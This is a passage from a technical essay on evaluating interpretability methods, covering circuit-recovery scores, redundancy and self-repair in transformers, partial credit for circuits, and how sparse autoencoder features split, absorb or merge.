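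The hardest result to interpret is a circuit that is highly faithful but overlaps little with the reference. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for such cases by training circuits with a penalty for reusing the edges of an earlier one. They found two IOI circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that share 96 edges. Random circuits of those sizes would share about 46. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit favoured the right name on every prompt. If the first were the reference, the second would have a recall of 8% and a precision of 7%. Networks do often have more than one route to an answer, and Chen and colleagues argue that benchmarks based on a reference wrongly assume a single correct mechanism.

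But a circuit can also produce the right answer in a way that the intact network does not. Chen and colleagues found a three-edge circuit in GPT-2 small that picks the right name 86.7% of the time. It runs from the embeddings through the first MLP to the value input of head 7 in layer 10, and then to the output. That head is one of the two negative name movers, which lower the score of any name they attend to. With its queries and keys cut off, it presumably attends to every position equally, and so lowers the score of the name that appears twice more than that of the name that appears once. This favours the right answer, whereas in the intact network the head works against it, so the circuit misrepresents the head's role.

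The best argument for keeping overlap scores is that if we know how a network computes its answer, a circuit with different parts is a wrong account of it, however well that circuit performs in isolation. The causal test can even make the right circuit look unfaithful, as it did for some of InterpBench's trained-in circuits. It therefore makes sense to give overlap more weight than faithfulness for compiled and trained-in circuits, provided that the ablation used to find the circuit suits the reference.

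*Have Faith in Faithfulness* also allows that overlap could measure completeness. Comparing a circuit with a complete reference would reveal missing parts that a faithfulness score can miss, such as negative name movers. But circuits found by hand are often incomplete, so it is better to measure the faithfulness of such a reference before scoring other circuits against it.

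## How redundancy and self-repair separate the scores

Two circuits with different parts can both reproduce a network's behaviour, partly because networks often contain several parts that can do the same job. Removing one of these parts changes little, so a method that selects parts by their large effects will miss it. A structural score counts the missing part as an error, while faithfulness may stay perfect. Attention heads that push against the right answer cause a related disagreement between the scores, because leaving them out can make a circuit score better.

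### A part with no effect

Conmy and colleagues built a very small example, a one-layer transformer in which two attention heads output $x$ and $y$ and the MLP combines them:

$$1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x-y).$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If both heads output 0, the result is 1 − 1 = 0. If only one outputs 1, the ReLU term is zero and the result is 1. If both output 1, ReLU turns −1 into zero and the result is again 1, so this is an OR gate.

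On the single test prompt, both heads output 1. Setting $x$ to zero leaves the result at 1, and so does setting $y$ to zero, but setting both to zero changes it to 0. Both heads are part of the mechanism by construction, yet neither has any effect when removed alone. The three search methods recovered different amounts of it:

- ACDC found one input. It removes the first input it tries, since nothing changes, and then has to keep the other. The order of the search decides which one survives.
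- Head importance scoring found neither. Its score depends on the gradient, which is zero when both heads output 1 because ReLU is flat there. It also kept an input node that plays no role.
- Subnetwork probing found one input and several extra nodes, some of which Conmy and colleagues could not explain.

ACDC's circuit is perfectly faithful but includes only one of the two inputs, so its recall on them is 50%. Edge attribution patching has the same weakness as head importance scoring, but averaging the gradient along a path helps. If both inputs fall together from 1 to 0, the gradient is 0 for the first half of the path and 1 for the second, so each input scores 0.5.

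An AND gate, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y-1)$, outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. The two gates need opposite directions of patching. Noising puts a corrupted value into a clean run, and denoising puts a clean value into a corrupted run. Suppose that both inputs are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one:

| Test of a single input | OR gate | AND gate |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt it in a clean run | Output stays at 1 | Output falls from 1 to 0 |
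| Restore it in a corrupted run | Output rises from 0 to 1 | Output stays at 0 |

Noising reveals both inputs of an AND gate and neither input of an OR gate, and denoising does the reverse. Denoising finds both OR inputs only if each is restored on its own. A search that restores inputs one after another and stops when the output is right will find only one of them.

Even testing in both directions can miss relevant inputs when gates are combined. In "($a$ and $b$) or ($c$ and $d$)", corrupting $a$ alone changes nothing because $c$ and $d$ still work, and restoring $a$ alone changes nothing because $b$ is still corrupted. The same holds for the other three inputs. Detecting them requires changing inputs in pairs, such as restoring $a$ and $b$ together.

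More varied prompts can also help. If only $x$ is 1 on some prompts and only $y$ is 1 on others, ordinary noising will find both. They don't help when the two parts respond to the same information, as copies of a name-moving head do.

### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues came across redundancy while checking whether they had found every name mover in the IOI circuit. They ablated the three name movers they had found, all at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then searched the ablated network for heads that affected the output directly, and called the eight strongest "backup name movers".

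These backup heads are already active in the intact network, where four of them behave much like name movers, two copy both names, and the other two favour different occurrences of the subject's name. Rushing and Nanda (2024) also report in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that the backup heads move names in more general text.

Each of the OR gate's inputs does the same thing whether or not the other is present. Backup heads, however, change what they do when the name movers are ablated, an example of self-repair. Wang and colleagues suspected this came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

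### How much later components repair

McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer's output is replaced with its output on another prompt and everything downstream recomputes. The total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since replacing a layer's output can also disrupt later layers.

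Later layers were compensating. When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Late MLPs also normally lower the logit of the top answer, and they lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. (At layer 23, compensation explained 92% of the variance in the downstream changes, but this measures how predictable the response was, not how much it restored.)

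Rushing and Nanda studied single attention heads on ordinary text in several families of models. They define

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

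Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it more than made up for the ablated head's effect, so ablating a helpful head raised the logit of the correct token.

Rushing and Nanda identified two causes. One is LayerNorm, the rescaling step that divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to its length. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so the network divides by a smaller number $S'$ and the remaining logits grow. With no other downstream response,

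$$\Delta\text{logit}=\Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

If the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale repairs more than half of the damage, even though no other component responds.

Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that LayerNorm makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. To calculate this, they limited the share on each token to between 0 and 100%. Elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity.

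The other cause of self-repair is neurons that partly cancel what earlier components write. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often account for much of this repair. When Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in Llama-7B, the most active repairing neuron made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons differ between prompts. In a test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most active on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

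These causes affect a reference circuit differently. Researchers can add a backup head to the list of components, and they can also add a cancelling neuron, though its role is to oppose the answer. Adding edges can't account for the change in LayerNorm's scale, because that change isn't a separate edge. It makes the ablated head look less important than it was.

Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair harms circuit discovery less than it might seem to. A method only has to decide whether a component belongs in the circuit, and the most important components have effects large enough to stand out even after partial repair. They concede that borderline components may be misclassified. In benchmarks, borderline edges can decide the ranking of methods with close scores.

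### Heads that lower the score

A search that maximises the logit difference may remove the IOI circuit's two negative name movers, because they lower it. A search that minimises KL divergence should keep them, but Conmy and colleagues report that ACDC kept them only at very small thresholds, which also keep a great many other edges.

Negative heads also contribute to self-repair. Rushing and Nanda cite earlier work in which ablating certain heads left negative heads with less to suppress, which partly explains the backup behaviour on the IOI task.

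Recall and faithfulness can rank circuits differently. Wang and colleagues' naive circuit, which leaves out the negative and backup name movers, contains 13 of the full circuit's 26 heads. Its recall against the full circuit is therefore 50%, but it is more faithful than the full circuit.

The table shows how omitting each kind of part affects the scores, assuming that the reference includes that part and the rest of the circuit is correct.

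| Part left out | Recall | Circuit run alone | Test that reveals the part |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input of an OR gate | Falls | Behaves the same | Restore it alone, or ablate both inputs |
| One input of an AND gate | Falls | Fails | Corrupt it alone |
| Backup heads | Falls | Changes little | Ablate the regular heads, then search again |
| Negative heads | Falls | Favours the right answer more strongly | Compare with the full network, using KL divergence or CMD |

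CPR rewards circuits that outscore the network, so a method with low recall and high CPR may have found the helpful parts and omitted the opposing ones.

### How far joint ablation helps

Completeness tests can reveal redundant parts, but only if the tester knows which components to remove together. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 possible pairs and 487,344 triples, and the edges of the IOI graph form about 542 million pairs. Even testing triples would not have been enough for the name movers, because the model could still do the task with all three removed.

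Wang and colleagues took a more practical approach. They ablated the parts they had already found, searched again, and repeated. This found the backup heads with a manageable number of experiments, but it doesn't guarantee completeness, as their own greedy search later showed.

Repeated ablation also moves the network further from normal operation, so the parts found in later rounds may do nothing for the task in the intact network. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the layer that normally supplies an answer is responsible for it, or the components that replace that layer after an ablation. Joint ablation can identify both the layer and its replacements, but it doesn't show which belong in the reference.

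Some of the apparent repair is easier to avoid. Rushing and Nanda recommend either holding LayerNorm's scale at its original value during the ablation or avoiding zero ablation, which disturbs the residual stream's norm most. They also suggest patching individual paths instead of whole components.

The benchmarks with the most reliable references probably understate the problem of redundancy. Compiled programs have little need for spare copies of a step, and the training of the later InterpBench models discourages backups. A method could do well on these networks and still handle redundancy badly in a language model.

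### Counting the valid circuits

When several parts of a network are interchangeable, several circuits can pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to run every possible subgraph as a separate network, and they found 85 that always gave the right answer.

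Méloux and colleagues also found an average of 536 valid interpretations per circuit by assigning logic gates to neurons wherever the assignment fitted the activations. Two candidate algorithms both had perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and there were 159 different ways of locating them in the network.

The problem grew with network size. When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the reduction levelled off after four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

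The 85 circuits found in the XOR network aren't necessarily separate mechanisms. A circuit qualifies if its answers are right, even if it isn't minimal, so some of the 85 may be other circuits with a harmless edge added. Many of the 85 would probably fail stricter tests, such as completeness. But Méloux and colleagues report that preferring simpler circuits still left more than one candidate.

### Seventy-five circuits for copying

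*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* looks for the same problem in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The main task is copying. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again, and the model should continue with the target. The researchers drew the words from four bands of training-data frequency, with a mix of the bands as a control condition. They ran ACDC on three fresh samples of prompts for each model and condition, which gave 75 circuits.

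Circuits from the same frequency band differed in their edges almost as much as circuits from different bands. In Pythia-1.4b, the average Jaccard overlap was 0.385 between runs on the same band and 0.366 between runs on different bands. In Pythia-70m, the figures were 0.795 and 0.763. If one of the Pythia-1.4b circuits were the reference, another run of the same method on the same kind of prompt would typically get an $F_1$ of only about 0.56, which corresponds to the overlap of 0.385.

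The differences had little effect on performance. Circuits did about as well on a new sample from their own band as on the sample used to find them, with accuracy ratios from 0.990 to 1.017. To test whether edges found in only one condition had a specialised role, the researchers added them to the edges found in all five. The improvement on other conditions was 81% to 97% as large as on the condition where ACDC had found the edges.

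The performance that the shared core recovers depends heavily on how the core is defined. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in the models above 70M. Edges found in all five recovered less, ranging from 71% of circuit accuracy in the smallest model to 14% in the largest. This is expected if circuits need some route through a part of the network but can take different ones. The strict core would then leave out all the alternative routes, because none of them appears in every circuit.

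The circuits were not entirely interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits found on rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on more common words, while circuits found on more common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement also found broad transfer between frequency bands, but the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

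### Would the tests have noticed a real difference?

Finding no specialisation means little if the tests can't detect it. Ten small transformers were therefore trained on a task with two rules, where the first token of the prompt determines which rule applies. One rule is to copy an answer from the prompt. The other is to ignore most of the prompt and look up the answer in a table memorised during training.

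Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, separate ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and the memorised table relied on MLPs. When the researchers ran their full procedure on these six, repeated circuits for the same rule had a Jaccard overlap of 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.211, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

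So the procedure can detect a large difference between mechanisms. But this is a fairly easy test because one rule depends on attention and the other on MLPs. Two copying mechanisms that used many of the same heads would be harder to tell apart. The researchers acknowledge that their control doesn't show whether the procedure would detect competing mechanisms in an ordinary pretrained model, or whether it recovers known edges. They also made one decision per edge for all token positions, so the circuits wouldn't show whether two bands used the same edge at different positions.

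The study leaves open how much of the redundancy is in the models. ACDC may have chosen arbitrarily among edges that hardly matter, or the models may contain several working routes. The researchers consider the second explanation consistent with their results but not established, and say that testing it would require ablating several circuits together. Removing a circuit's edges from the network reduced accuracy to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to at most 0.44% for the rest, which is evidence against completely separate routes. If a separate route existed, the network should have kept working, as the OR gate does when it loses one input. The alternative routes more likely share some essential connections.

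### One circuit or a set of them

One response is to replace the single reference with a set $\mathcal R$ of equivalent circuits and score a recovered circuit $C$ against its closest match:

$$\max_{R\in\mathcal R}F_1(C,R).$$

For the OR gate, the set would contain a circuit with $x$ and a circuit with $y$, so ACDC would get a perfect score for finding one input. But a method that found both would have only 50% input precision against either reference, and an $F_1$ of 0.67. The set should therefore also contain the circuit with both inputs.

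For a language model, nobody can list every acceptable circuit. Accepting every circuit that gets the right answer would also be too lenient, because some of those circuits use components in ways the intact network does not. A larger set of accepted circuits also makes a close match by chance more likely, so the score needs a comparison with random circuits of the same size. Requiring only the edges that all the circuits share fails for the OR gate, whose circuits have no input in common.

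Alternatively, the true circuit can be defined to include every redundant part. ACDC's recall on the OR gate's inputs is then 50%. That is the right score for anyone who wants to disable the behaviour, because ablating the one input that ACDC found would leave the output unchanged. Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion reflects the same view. This definition needs a limit, because combining all 85 of the XOR circuits might take in most of the network, and precision would then mean very little. A reasonable limit is to include parts that carry information about the task in the intact network, and to list separately the parts that start to do so only after an ablation.

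The inclusive reading describes a network better, since the OR gate has two inputs even if a search returns only one. The set is better for judging whether a method has found a working explanation. A reference that groups interchangeable parts can serve both purposes. One score is the share of groups in which the method found at least one part, and the other is the share of all parts it found. On the OR gate's inputs, ACDC would score 100% on the first and 50% on the second, and head importance scoring would score zero on both.

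Grouping is straightforward when researchers build in the redundancy. In an ordinary language model, they would have to estimate the groups from joint ablations and repeated searches. Repeated searches are useful even without groups, because they show how consistent a method's results are. If two runs of the same method have an $F_1$ of only 0.56 against each other, another method that scores 0.56 against one of them may be just as good.

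## What credit a partly correct recovery deserves

An $F_1$ of 0.56 can come from a method that found about half of the mechanism exactly, or from one that found nearly all of it in slightly the wrong form. Precision and recall don't distinguish these cases, because each edge either matches the reference or doesn't. The mismatch often arises because the reference and the recovered circuit use different units.

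Suppose a reference circuit has two edges, one from head A to the query of head B and one from B to the output. A method returns the correct edge from B to the output, but connects A to B's key instead of its query. It scores 100% at head level because it found both heads. If the graph gives each head separate query, key and value inputs, only one of the two returned edges is correct, so precision and recall are both 50%.

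A recovery that scores 100% could still contain a serious mistake. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads write into the name movers' queries, which changes what the name movers attend to. Writing into the keys instead would be a different mechanism, because it would change how strongly a position attracts attention. A circuit with only the key connections would probably fail when run alone.

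But the 50% is also a little odd. Someone who knew only that A feeds B and guessed the input at random would score 67% on average. A method that returned all three inputs would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an $F_1$ of 0.67, so it would score higher than a method that returned only a wrong input.

### Turning components into edges

A list of heads can be compared with a list of edges only after one is converted into the other. Reducing edges to heads discards the connections between them, and converting heads to edges requires assuming which connections belong to the circuit. Subnetwork probing and head importance scoring both select nodes, so Conmy and colleagues counted every edge between two selected nodes as recovered.

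Converting recovered components into edges by including every possible connection between them lowers precision. A chain of ten components in ten different layers has nine edges, but each component can read from all the earlier ones, so the conversion produces 45. A method that found exactly the right components would therefore have an edge precision of 20%. Missing components also lower edge recall. A method that finds 80% of the components recovers about 64% of the edges between them, if its misses are spread evenly.

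Miller and colleagues point out that the conversion can make the correct ordering of edges impossible. For example, if a circuit is a chain from A to B to C, and there is also a useless edge from A directly to C, no node scores can rank both chain edges above the useless one. As the threshold falls, an edge enters the circuit when its lower-scoring end does. Whichever of A and C scores lower is also an end of a chain edge, so that chain edge can't enter before the useless one.

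Conmy and colleagues also computed AUROCs over nodes, which they consider fairer to methods that select nodes. For head importance scoring, the AUROC rose from 0.679 to 0.909 on the compiled program that computes the fraction of "x" tokens, but fell from 0.789 to 0.668 on IOI. The drop may be partly because the IOI reference was also produced by an expansion, so it contains some of the edges invented for the method.

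That expansion and the MLP connections brought the reference to 1,041 edges. A single arrow in the published diagram, from the four S-inhibition heads to the three name movers, became 12 edges into the name movers' queries. If only some of those pairs matter, a method that correctly leaves out the others loses recall.

Expanding each arrow into every pair of heads also gives more weight to larger classes. An arrow from the four S-inhibition heads to the eight backup name movers would become 32 edges, although the backups matter much less in the intact network than the regular name movers. Giving each arrow the same total weight and dividing it among the pairs could correct this.

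There are other choices to make within a class. For Greater-Than, Conmy and colleagues connected MLPs in the same group to one another but did not connect heads in the same group. On Docstring, the eight published heads have 464 edges when all their connections are included, while the reference has 37. If a method found exactly those eight heads and all their connections were counted, its precision would be at most 8%.

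### One head with two jobs

Most automated methods decide whether to keep an edge once for all token positions. This can merge two separate jobs into one. In one Docstring prompt, a Python function has the adjacent arguments "size" and "shape". The documentation has just described "size", so the model should name "shape" next.

Head 4 in layer 1 contributes in two places. At the comma after "size" in the function's definition, it copies "size" from the previous token. At the end of the prompt, it attends to "size" in the documentation and copies it. Later heads combine the two results to find the argument that comes after "size".

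The original analysts could separate these jobs because they patched each position individually. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that ACDC's output can't separate them, since its graph has a single node for the head. If a method found only one of the jobs, its recall on this head would be 100% in a graph without positions and 50% in a graph with them.

Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, describe how ignoring positions harms both precision and recall. Precision falls because the circuit has to include an edge at every position even if the network needs it at only one. Recall falls when an edge's scores cancel across positions. If an edge scores +100 at one position and −95 at another, the sum is only 5, so a method that adds the scores may discard it.

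The effect of cancellation was measured by ranking GPT-2 small's edges for IOI in two ways, one that lets scores at different positions cancel and one that doesn't. The top 1% of edges in the two rankings differed by 17.1%, compared with only 3.9% when the same ranking method was used on different subsets of the data.

Positions are harder to compare across prompts of different lengths. Haklay and colleagues use a schema that assigns each stretch of text a role, so that "war" and "Black Plague" can both count as the subject. An edge connects two roles, and its score is the sum of the token-level scores between them, averaged over prompts. When they run the circuit, they keep every token-level edge that the circuit's role-level edges cover.

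Converting both the reference and the recovered circuit to roles would be a sensible way to compare them at the same level. The same problems would remain on a smaller scale, because scores can cancel within a role and the circuit has to include all of the role's tokens.

Positions also affect scores that don't use a reference. When Miller and colleagues restricted the Docstring circuit to the positions its discoverers had specified, it scored low, which suggests that it also does significant work at other positions. A test that ignores positions gives the circuit credit for that work, even though the circuit's description omits it.

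### Counting a fraction of a component

To compare circuits of equal size, Mueller and colleagues convert whole components and neurons to edges, as mentioned earlier. The formula is a weighted edge count:

$$|C|=\sum_{(u,v)\in C}\frac{|N_u\cap N_C|}{|N_u|}.$$

Here $N_u$ is the set of neurons in component $u$, meaning the dimensions of its output vector, and $N_C$ is the set of neurons in the circuit. Suppose a component has 768 neurons and 100 outgoing edges. Including the whole component counts as 100 edges, and including 192 of its neurons counts as 25. Including three of its edges with all its neurons counts as three.

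The formula counts every neuron as an equal share of a component. If a single neuron carries the whole signal, the circuit's size is 100/768, or 0.13 edges. If the same signal lies along a direction that uses all 768 neurons, the size is 100 edges. The size therefore depends on both how much of the component the task uses and how the signal lines up with the neurons.

Whole components add many edges under this count, especially early ones. In GPT-2 small, with separate query, key and value inputs, a head in the first layer has 409 outgoing edges. That is more than 1% of the graph's edges, so a circuit limited to 1% can't include a complete first-layer head. A head in the last layer has two outgoing edges.

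Mueller and colleagues think this penalty is why circuits made of nodes score poorly. On IOI in GPT-2 small, attribution patching had a CMD of 0.38 when it selected nodes and 0.03 when it selected edges (0 is best). Some of the penalty is fair, because a node circuit includes connections that may do nothing. But a researcher who only wants to know which heads matter could learn that from a node circuit with a bad score.

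### Running the components or running the edges

Units also affect causal scores. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares two ways of running a circuit. In edge-level evaluation, only the selected edges carry clean activations. In source-level evaluation, any component with at least one selected outgoing edge keeps all its outgoing edges. According to the study, most circuit research tests whole components, as source-level evaluation does.

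The researchers tested the edges that ACDC had selected in all five word-frequency conditions. Across the five Pythia models, the accuracy of these edges ranged from 0.12 to 0.62 at edge level and from 0.51 to 0.99 at source level. The gap between the two levels was 22 percentage points in the smallest model and the 85 points mentioned earlier in the largest. The shared edges touch between 48% and 91% of the circuit's nodes, so keeping all of those nodes' outputs restores many connections that were not in the set.

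Source-level evaluation fairly tests claims about which components matter. When the claim is about connections, it gives a method credit for edges the method didn't select. It would also hide the mistake in the example with heads A and B, because A's output would reach B's query whether or not the circuit included that edge.

The extra edges don't always raise the score. The IOI circuit scored higher in Miller and colleagues' edge-level tests than in their node-level ones, possibly because some of the connections it leaves out push the model away from the right answer.

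### Features that split, absorb or merge

Learned features can also be partly right in several ways. In splitting, several latents each cover some occurrences of one true feature. In absorption, a latent for a general feature stays inactive when a more specific feature is present, and the latent for the specific feature represents both. In merging, one latent represents several features.

Three small cases show how differently the scores treat these errors. In all of them, the true directions are orthogonal.

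- **Splitting:** "Dog" is present in 100 samples. Four latents all have exactly its direction, and each is active on a different 25 samples.
- **Absorption:** Of the 100 dogs, 20 are golden retrievers. One latent has the "dog" direction but is active only on the other 80. Another is active on the 20 golden retrievers and points along the sum of the "dog" and "golden retriever" directions.
- **Merging:** Two unrelated features are present in 50 samples each, never together. One latent points along the sum of their directions and is active on all 100 samples.

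| | One-to-one, by direction (MCC) | One-to-one, by activity (mean $F_1$) | Many-to-one, by activity (mean $F_1$) | Subspace overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | 1 | 0.40 | 1 | 1 |
| Absorption | 0.85 | 0.94 | 1 | 1 |
| Merging | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |

A one-to-one comparison of directions gives splitting a perfect score, because one of the four latents is enough for a match. Comparing activity gives only 0.40, because that latent is inactive for three quarters of the dogs. For absorption, the direction score is lower than the activity score, because the "golden retriever" latent is active at exactly the right times but its direction is half "dog".

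Many-to-one matching lets a group of latents represent one feature. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) uses it to compare latents with attributes that people labelled in images. For each attribute, the procedure selects a set of latents and computes the $F_1$ between the set's activity and the labels. A latent can belong to several sets, so the merged latent in the table scores 0.67 for both of its features.

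Giving credit to a group of latents is risky because a large dictionary can match almost any feature by combining enough of them. An SAE with a separate latent for every common word could match "starts with S" very well by combining hundreds of them, even though it has no latent for the letter. Selecting the group on one set of samples and scoring it on another would not reveal this, because the same words would occur in both. Reporting the group's size along with its score is more informative.

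*Tree SAE* (2026) applies David Chanin and colleagues' stricter test to latents that detect a word's first letter. The test uses a classifier limited to a few latents to find the best one for the letter. If adding another latent raises $F_1$ by more than 0.03, the test counts the feature as split. It measures absorption by counting the words where the selected latents fail to detect the letter even though a linear classifier's direction for that letter is present.

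*Tree SAE* treats a latent as representing a letter only if its $F_1$ exceeds 0.4. A latent that fires only on that letter needs a recall above 25% to pass, so a letter split evenly over four or more latents would count as missing rather than split.

Absorption can also be partial. *C²R* (2026) describes it with a number $\alpha$ for how much of one feature another latent has absorbed. Suppose the "golden retriever" latent points along its own true direction plus $\alpha$ times the "dog" direction. Its cosine with the true direction is then $1/\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$, which is 0.71 for $\alpha=1$, 0.89 for $\alpha=0.5$ and 0.97 for $\alpha=0.25$. With a recovery threshold of 0.95, only the last would count as a full match.

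### When the feature is a subspace

Some features may need more than one dimension. A day of the week, for instance, could be a position on a circle. An SAE that can use only one latent at a time for this feature needs ten latents around the circle to keep the cosine between every point and its nearest latent at 0.95 or above.

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves a general version of this. If a feature has more dimensions than the number of latents that can be active for it at once, an SAE can reach low reconstruction error only by splitting it. Scoring the ten latents individually would then penalise the SAE for splitting that its design makes unavoidable.

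Subspace overlap compares the whole space that the latents span with the space of the true feature. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) gives the formula

$$\mathrm{overlap}(\mathcal A,\mathcal B)=\frac{1}{\min(d_{\mathcal A},d_{\mathcal B})}\,\mathrm{Tr}(P_{\mathcal A}P_{\mathcal B}),$$

where $d_{\mathcal A}$ and $d_{\mathcal B}$ are the dimensions of the two subspaces and $P_{\mathcal A}$ and $P_{\mathcal B}$ project onto them. The score is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 1 whenever the smaller one lies inside the larger. The ten latents span the plane of the circle, so they score 1, which seems right.

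The same property explains the last column of the table. The merged latent lies inside the plane of its two features, so it scores 1 even though it doesn't distinguish them. Dividing by the larger dimension would lower its score to 0.5. Large groups of latents also score well by chance, since a random 50-dimensional subspace of a 100-dimensional space has an expected overlap of 0.5 with any single direction. Subspace overlap is therefore a good score for a feature that has several dimensions, but not for testing whether an SAE has separated several features.

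It is also unclear how often these errors occur when recovery is poor. Plascencia found splitting in 5 of 20 runs with twice as many latents as true features. Merging never occurred, even when every feature belonged to a nested pair, where theory predicts it. But most latents in these runs were far from any true feature, so the dictionaries may have been too inaccurate for their errors to fit any of the three descriptions.

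### Four ways to give partial credit

For circuits, the main options are to count edges, count complete paths, weight parts by their causal effect, or convert the recovered and known circuits to coarser units. These options can give the same circuit very different scores.

We can extend the earlier example with a second path. The reference's main path runs from the input through head A and head B's query to the output, and carries 90% of the effect. A minor path from the input through head C to the output carries the other 10%. The recovered circuit is correct except that its main path enters B through the key instead of the query.

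| Score | Result | What it can reward wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of heads | 100% | The right components with the wrong connections |
| Recall of edges | 80% | Pieces of a broken path |
| Recall of edges, each weighted by the effect of patching it alone | 69% | Pieces of a broken path, if each has a large effect |
| Recall of paths | 50% | Minor paths as much as major ones |
| Recall of paths, weighted by effect | 10% | Whatever the chosen ablation makes look important |

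The last score agrees with what the circuit would probably do when run alone, because only the minor path is intact. But it is also the least practical score. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so nobody can list them all for a large reference. Path counts also exaggerate the weight of large classes. Three classes of four heads, each fully connected to the next, contain 32 edges but 64 paths, and missing one head in the middle class loses 16 of those paths.

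Weighting by effect fails when parts are redundant. Both inputs of the OR gate would get a weight of zero, so a method could miss both without losing credit. The weights can also concentrate on parts that nearly every task needs. With the effects Gupta and colleagues measured on IOI, for example, the score would mostly depend on whether the method found GPT-2 small's first MLP.

Coarser units make a good score easier to get by chance. If a method picked 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads at random, its expected precision against the IOI circuit would be 18%, while randomly chosen edges would have a precision of about 3%. If only layers were scored, a circuit with one arbitrary head in each layer would match any reference circuit that uses all twelve layers.

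All the scores in the table are also forms of recall, so they need a matching precision score or a limit on circuit size. Interchange intervention accuracy gives partial credit too, but it is a fraction of trials and doesn't show which part of the structure is wrong.

I would convert the finer description to the coarser one, because converting the other way adds edges that nobody claimed. When both circuits specify head inputs or token positions, it helps to report the score at that level and at the level above. In the example, the scores of 100% for heads and 80% for edges show that the mistake is in the connections, and running the circuit would show that the wrong connection is on the path that matters most.

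## Whether good reconstruction means the right features were found

Since nobody knows a language model's true features, researchers usually judge an SAE by how well it reconstructs activations with few active latents, or by whether its latents are useful for detecting concepts and editing the model's answers. Those who favor reconstruction argue that an SAE limited to a few directions per sample should make large errors if the directions are wrong. Two 2026 studies tested this on synthetic data, and in both, SAEs reconstructed the data well by the usual standards even though most of their directions were wrong.

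The usual measure of reconstruction is explained variance,

$$\text{EV}=1-\frac{\mathbb E\,\|a-\hat a\|^2}{\mathbb E\,\|a-\mathbb E[a]\|^2},$$

which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that is no better than always outputting the average activation.

### Most of the variance, few of the features

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* trained four types of SAE on its 3,200 synthetic features, with the number of active latents set to match the data. The four types were TopK; BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents across a whole batch; JumpReLU, which learns an activation threshold for each latent; and Matryoshka, which trains smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones.

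In a setting where all features were equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK matched only 3 of the 3,200 features at a cosine similarity above 0.8, whereas TopK matched 99.9%.

In the other setting, the most common features appeared in about 6% of samples and the rarest in about three per million. Each of the four types explained around 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

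These recovery rates count every feature once, however rare. With this distribution, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. An SAE that learns only common features can therefore describe much of the data while missing most of the features, but it would still fail anyone looking for a rare concept.

The researchers also tried the four types on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, with two settings for the number of active latents:

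| SAE | Active latents | Explained variance | MMCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 100 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| TopK | 20 | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| BatchTopK | 100 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| JumpReLU | 100 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| JumpReLU | 20 | 0.844 | 0.441 |
| Matryoshka | 100 | 0.840 | 0.375 |
| BatchTopK | 20 | 0.799 | 0.322 |
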